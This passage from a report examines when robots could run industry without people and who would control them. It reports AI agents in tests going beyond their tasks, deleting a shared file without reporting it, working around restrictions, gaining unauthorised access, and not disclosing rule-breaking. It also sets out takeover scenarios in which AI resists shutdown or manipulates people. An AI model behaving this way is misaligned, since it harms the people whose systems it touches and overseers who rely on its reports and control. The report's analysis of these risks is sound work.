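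If replacing a robot takes 2,000 hours of robot work in all, a robot that lasts 16,000 hours has 14,000 left for other jobs, but one that lasts 1,000 hours can't replace itself. Lee thinks steel and plastic may never fully match living tissue, just as aircraft outperform birds in some respects but can't land on a branch. But he accepts that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could do most tasks if someone fitted the world's machines with bigger knobs.

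### What would change their minds

Both of them named evidence to watch over the next two or three years. Cotra wants to know whether engineers could build an excellent robot hand for $100 million, or whether nobody knows how. She would track how quickly robot hands improve and how many humanoid robots are made. She also expects machines to take over more tasks at chip factories and power plants. If that didn't happen, or if general-purpose robotics stagnated, she would forecast a longer timeline.

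Lee would watch the number of humanoids, what they can do, and above all what they cost to buy and repair. A rapid increase in the number of humanoids, even ones that weren't very good, would suggest to him that he was wrong. If robotics advanced quickly but factories bought few humanoids, he would conclude that specialised machines were doing 95 to 99 per cent of each job and that people were still essential for the rest.

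Results from the second half of 2026 bear on several of these tests. Figure's home trials are evidence against stagnation, although the success rate was far below what a factory needs. Bedrock's excavators are the kind of specialised machine that Lee expects, with people still doing the jobs around them. Neither result measures how good robot hands have become or how much humanoids cost to repair.

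Humanoid shipments are the hardest evidence to interpret, because they show that makers can build the robots quickly but not that employers find them useful. Shipments are still doubling about every six months, which looks like the rapid increase Lee described, but only about 4,000 machines worldwide went to manufacturing, warehousing and logistics in the first half of the year.

The count may also soon stop being a good indicator because a shortage of precision gears could hold it down. If annual output kept quadrupling from about 64,000 in 2026, it would pass a million in 2028. Denain and Rivière estimate that today's gear supply allows about half that. Unless gear makers expand in time, shipments could stall in 2028 even if the robots had become good enough to prove Lee wrong.

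## Who would control the robots, and what do the forecasts assume about it?

Cotra and Lee argue about when machines could keep an industry going without people, but not about whose orders the machines would follow. "Control" here can mean whether a machine follows its instructions, whether a person can stop it, whether an outsider can take it over, or who owns and commands the whole fleet. A machine can do well on some of these and badly on others. For example, an excavator might follow every instruction and stop at the press of a button, but run software that its maker could change overnight on 10,000 machines.

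### Stopping a machine

Most industrial robots have a red emergency stop button that works independently of the program that moves the robot. Pressing it triggers a safety circuit that halts the robot and cuts power to its motors. Some robots cut the power at once, while others brake first. A humanoid may have to sit or kneel before its power goes off, because it can't balance without power.

A safety-rated system must meet a limit on how often it fails dangerously. At performance level d, a common grade for industrial robots, the limit is one dangerous failure per million hours. A million robots each running 4,000 hours a year at that limit would have 4,000 such failures a year. Most would do no harm, because a failed stop can hurt somebody only if it is needed at the time. But the grade covers only the safety function, not how often the AI driving the robot will make a bad decision.

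ISO revised its main standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218, in 2025. The new edition covers the robot and its installation, and adds cyber security requirements for cases where an attack could endanger people. That year ISO was still developing a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for walking robots and others that have to balance.

In the European Union, a new Machinery Regulation will apply from 20 January 2027, replacing a 2006 directive. The version published in May (EUR-Lex, 2026) requires an emergency stop on most machines. The stop must work in every operating mode, and releasing it must not restart the machine, only allow it to be restarted. It must back up other protection, such as guards, not replace it.

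Machines that learn must meet extra requirements. Their control systems must keep them within a defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct them at all times. A driverless excavator would have to work in a protected enclosure, detect people and obstacles nearby, or both. Its remote supervisor could only stop it, start it or move it to a safe position, and would have to see its surroundings, directly or indirectly, to do so. The machine must not be able to run when the supervisory function is off. Supervision need not be constant, so one person could still look after many machines.

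Under the Regulation, a company that alters a machine after its sale may take on the maker's legal responsibilities if the maker didn't plan the change and the change adds a hazard or raises a risk. A firm that made old excavators driverless would therefore probably have to prove that the whole converted machine was safe, not just the kit it added.

The EU's rules for AI in machines are still incomplete. A law in force since 27 July moves the requirements for high-risk AI in machines from the AI Act to the Machinery Regulation, according to *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), a briefing from EUROGIP, a French body that follows occupational risks. The European Commission has until 2 August 2028 to add them, the same date the Council of the EU gives for high-risk AI in other products.

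Few machines will count as high-risk at first. According to the Northern Ireland Department for the Economy's *Published Replacement EU Act Assessment of Impact* (2026), the AI must perform a safety function or be able to endanger people if it fails, and the machine must belong to a class subject to outside assessment. Software that detects people in front of an excavator's bucket could therefore qualify, but software that only helps the excavator dig faster would not.

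A stop button is also less useful once nobody can do the machine's job. California could bar Waymo from its freeways at once because passengers had other ways to travel. A water company that switched off its control software would need staff who could run the pumps. If Bainbridge is right, those staff would be out of practice, and after full automation there might be none.

### Do AI agents stay within their permissions?

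The best evidence on whether AI follows its instructions comes from software agents, which carry out tasks on computers with little supervision. The UK's AI Security Institute counts a model as cheating when it goes outside the scope of its task or does something the rules explicitly prohibit. In cybersecurity tests published in July 2026, all five models from OpenAI and Anthropic tried to cheat in some runs. According to the Chinese news site ifeng.com (凤凰网), the rates ranged from 7.8 per cent for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1 per cent for GPT-5.4.

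Nobody had prompted the models to cheat. AISI treats its figures as lower bounds because its automated monitor may miss some cases. When researchers asked the models whether they had broken the rules, their answers didn't always disclose it, although AISI cautions that cheating doesn't imply a human-like intention to deceive.

Newer AI models differ widely in how often they cheat on ordinary tasks. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security startup Gray Swan launched in December, tests agents in 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 per cent. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) gives 4.1 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and 62.8 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The highest rate is nearly 80 times the lowest, so a capable model need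 not cheat often.

Some of the cheating would matter in any workplace. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in shared storage. It deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report.

AI agents have also overstepped on real systems. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports that Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have, and in other cases worked around restrictions. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. The company found minimal real-world impact, but it has cut live web access for its internal evaluations, according to *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026).

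More serious cases came to light earlier in the year. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four in which Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Claude's instructions described a simulation with no internet connection, but a set-up mistake had connected it to the real internet. The first search covered about 141,000 transcripts in which Claude might have had internet access and found three of the incidents, or about one per 47,000 transcripts. This is not a reliable failure rate, because many of those runs may have had no connection and the search missed the fourth incident. A wider scan of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as severe.

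InternetUA reports that in July a group of OpenAI's agents left a controlled test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, while looking for answers to a cybersecurity test. Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* describes a UK evaluation in which agents running on both companies' models took unauthorised actions online.

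### From websites to valves

None of these tests involved heavy machinery, and most of the AI now running machines is much narrower than the agents tested. The system on ENEOS's crude oil unit in Kawasaki reads sensors and sets 13 valves. It can choose bad settings, but it can't fill in a form or break into another company's computers. Interlocks also limit the damage from bad settings.

The results are more relevant to a general AI that plans work and gives orders to machines. Binder notes that large language models already run robot arms, fly drones and program robot dogs. If they also ran a building site, they would bring whatever habits they had learned in training. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) reports the argument that such cheating is a warning about higher-stakes settings. Research that Anthropic published in August offers some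 support for this. According to InternetUA, the research found that models that learned to cheat during training went on to more serious misbehaviour.

The test percentages shouldn't be applied directly to real sites. Test designers presumably choose tasks that offer an opportunity to cheat, which many real jobs don't, but a site may also offer opportunities to cheat that no tester has thought of. If a rate of 0.8 per cent did hold on a site, an agent doing 50 jobs a day would break a rule about once every two and a half days.

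Some violations are easier to prevent in physical work than in computer work. A safety controller can keep a robot arm inside a fixed space without understanding the task, whereas it is much harder to write a simple rule for which web forms an agent may submit. But a machine can still do the wrong thing within its permitted space. An agent told to clear a storage yard might scrap a spare motor that another crew needed, even if every movement was safe. That mistake is harder to undo than deleting a file, which can often be restored from a backup.

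Anthropic's four incidents point to another risk. Developers train and test many machine controllers in simulators, so a general AI could mistake a real plant for a simulated one. An owner can reduce this risk by keeping test systems disconnected from real equipment and by enforcing the real equipment's safety limits even if the AI treats the plant as a simulation.

### Could an outsider take over the machines?

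An outsider who seizes a plant's control system can do physical damage even if the plant's software reliably follows commands. In December 2015, hackers took over control-room systems at Ukrainian electricity companies and cut off power to about 225,000 customers. The companies restored power within hours, partly because workers could go to the substations and operate the switches by hand. A grid with no field staff would recover more slowly from the same attack, unless its robots were on a separate system that still worked.

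Attackers can also compromise safety systems. In 2017, malicious software reached the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. These controllers are meant to protect people when other systems fail. The plant shut down, and no one was injured.

In December 2025, the US cyber security agency CISA, its Australian counterpart and partners in other countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, guidance on using AI in industrial control systems and other operational technology. The agencies advise owners to consider whether they need AI at all, keep people accountable for decisions, and make sure the plant can fail safely. They recommend sending data out of the control network to the AI where possible, so that the AI needs no permanent connection into the plant. They also advise against using large language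 models for safety decisions.

An AI that only gives advice, like the one at Evonik's plants, can work this way. An AI that sets valves needs a way to send them commands, so the owner has to accept more exposure to hacking in return for the savings. Retrofitting an old machine creates a similar trade-off, because it can replace a handwheel, which nobody can hack, with a motor and data link that someone might.

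Attackers may also have better tools. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) tested models on a simulated company network whose designers had reviewed its security and left no deliberate way in, and both models named in the title broke in. The researchers had switched off the models' safeguards against misuse, and the network was an office's, not a plant's. But an attack on office computers can stop physical work. In 2021 the American company Colonial Pipeline shut down its fuel pipeline for several days after criminals attacked its business systems.

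When robots share software, one attack could hijack all of them. Suppose 1,000 excavators each have a 1 per cent chance a year of being hijacked. If the attacks are unrelated, contractors lose about ten machines a year, which they can plan for. If all 1,000 depend on one update server with the same 1 per cent risk, the average loss is still ten a year, but contractors lose the whole fleet at once, about once a century. An industry that had replaced its human operators would find that much harder to survive.

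The EU's Machinery Regulation will require control systems to withstand reasonably foreseeable attacks and keep evidence of changes to their software. Manufacturers say they aren't ready. CECIMO's *Request for postponement of the application of cybersecurity provisions* (2026), a joint position from several parts of the industry, warned in January that companies might interpret and apply some requirements differently. According to the consultancy IBF Solutions, industry wanted to delay the main provisions until 11 December 2027, partly because the technical standard was late. EUROGIP's August briefing mentions no delay and still gives January 2027 as the Regulation's start date.

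### Who commands the fleet?

One person may own a connected machine while another possesses it and a third can command it. In 2022, Russian troops took farm machines worth millions of dollars from a John Deere dealer in Melitopol, Ukraine. CNN reported that the machines would not start when they reached Chechnya because someone had locked them remotely. A manufacturer or government with the same power could also disable a lawful owner's machines.

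Binder is concerned with command on a national scale. An automated economy could make weapons without defence workers and use them with fewer and fewer soldiers, so a small country could become a major military power. He calculates that a two-year head start in an economy that doubles every year would mean four times the production. More generally,

ratio of output = 2^(head start ÷ doubling time)

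If output doubles every 20 months, his figure for an economy that reinvests half of what it produces, the same head start gives about 2.3 times the production. That is a large advantage, but not obviously decisive against a country with nuclear weapons.

Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a conversation between the researchers Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill, considers whether authoritarian states could achieve industrial dominance even if they lose the race to AGI. Binder's model suggests they might do so by holding down consumption, which would let them reinvest more and grow faster. Voters in a democracy might not tolerate that for long.

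### Would governments still need their citizens?

Binder argues that automation could also change who holds power inside a country. Governments have needed their citizens as taxpayers and soldiers, which has given citizens some influence over them. If machines did the work and the fighting, that influence would disappear. Rulers who live on oil money can already ignore their people, and in his view full automation could make every state a "petrostate", though he doesn't consider this inevitable.

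The evidence from oil states is mixed. In 2001, the political scientist Michael Ross studied 113 countries and found that oil wealth tended to go with less democracy. In 2011, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over a much longer period and found no general tendency for oil and minerals to make them more authoritarian. Norway was a democracy before it discovered oil and remained one, so courts, elections and a free press can evidently outlast a government's need for income tax, at least for some decades. But even an oil state needs people to run its ministries, police its streets and staff its hospitals, so these cases don't show whether democracy would survive if a government needed neither its citizens' taxes nor their work.

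Soldiers also matter because they can refuse orders. The attempted coup in Moscow in 1991 failed partly because military units would not attack the parliament building. Robots that followed every order would remove this check. In a 2025 Forethought report on AI-enabled coups, Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued that a small group with loyal AI systems could seize power without many human supporters. Making machines more obedient reduces the danger from the machines themselves, but it can increase the danger from whoever commands them unless the law and the machines' design prevent the machines from carrying out illegal orders.

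Partial automation might give some workers more influence. American dockworkers won limits on automation because they could close ports, and the last people able to repair a national grid would have even more leverage. But a ruler could pay such a small group well and still ignore everyone else. Most citizens might therefore lose their economic influence long before automation was complete.

Binder's argument is more persuasive about the loss of one source of democratic power than about what that loss would lead to. The argument also depends on who owns the machines. If a few companies owned them, a government would still rely on those companies for taxes and weapons, so it might answer to their owners instead of its voters.

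### What if the machines don't obey?

Binder warns about owners and rulers whose machines obey them. The argument that AI could take over starts instead from the possibility that developers train very capable systems whose goals differ from the intended ones. People would try to correct or switch off such systems, which would give the systems a reason to gain power first. The systems might succeed if they controlled factories, weapons and networks.

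Kokotajlo told Rodriguez that he expects this by default, followed by human extinction. He thinks the AI could cause extinction simply because it would pursue its goals more effectively without people, even if it didn't hate them. He also expects power to be extremely concentrated. If a handful of companies each ran a million copies of their one to three smartest AIs, about ten minds would make almost every important decision. He gives humanity a 25 to 30 per cent chance of reaching the better future he has in mind, which would involve international agreements, hardware that lets countries check compliance, and a democratic process for choosing the AIs' values.

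In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra writes that an AI would have to become self-sufficient before killing everyone, because otherwise it would soon lose its electricity and spare parts. But she thinks AI systems could plausibly take power and keep firm control while still depending on people for important physical tasks. They might also manipulate or force people into building what they lacked. She therefore warns against waiting for self-sufficient AI before introducing safeguards.

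Her distinction makes sense, because human rulers have always depended on the farmers and soldiers they ruled. Dependence would still give people some leverage. If Lee is right that it will be decades before robots can replace human workers, technicians could stop maintaining the power stations, provided they recognised the danger and acted together. But dependence would keep an AI from killing everyone only if the AI aimed to survive and correctly judged what it needed. One that overestimated its robots could kill everyone and then stop working itself.

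The 2026 tests support only the early part of the takeover argument. They show that capable agents sometimes break rules to finish a task, so developers can't assume that training has given the agents exactly the intended goals. A plan to gain and hold power would require much more, including months of persistence and co-operation between many copies. The low cheating rates of the best models also suggest that developers can improve behaviour, though an AI that controlled much of industry would need far better than 99 per cent reliability.

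### Which forecasts assume obedience?

| Forecast | Do the machines obey? |
|---|---|
| Binder | Yes; the danger comes from owners and governments |
| Denain and Rivière | Yes, in effect; human engineers and workers run the factories |
| Jones and Tonetti | Yes, in effect; AI is a production technology with no goals of its own |
| Kokotajlo | No, unless people change course |
| Forethought | Left open |
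| Cotra, in Planned Obsolescence | Left open; she studies the possibility that they don't |

Forethought's note on the industrial explosion warns that a country that led in AI and robotics could gain a decisive advantage over the others, and that faster growth in robots could bring forward the date at which AI could overthrow humanity. The note does not estimate which is more likely.

Cotra's definition of self-sufficient AI depends only on what AI systems and their machines could do if everyone died, not on whether they obey people. A perfectly obedient fleet could meet it, and rebelling would not be enough to qualify. Obedience isn't a variable in the equations behind Binder's growth rates either. His political conclusions do depend on it, because a government can safely ignore its citizens only if its machines keep following orders.
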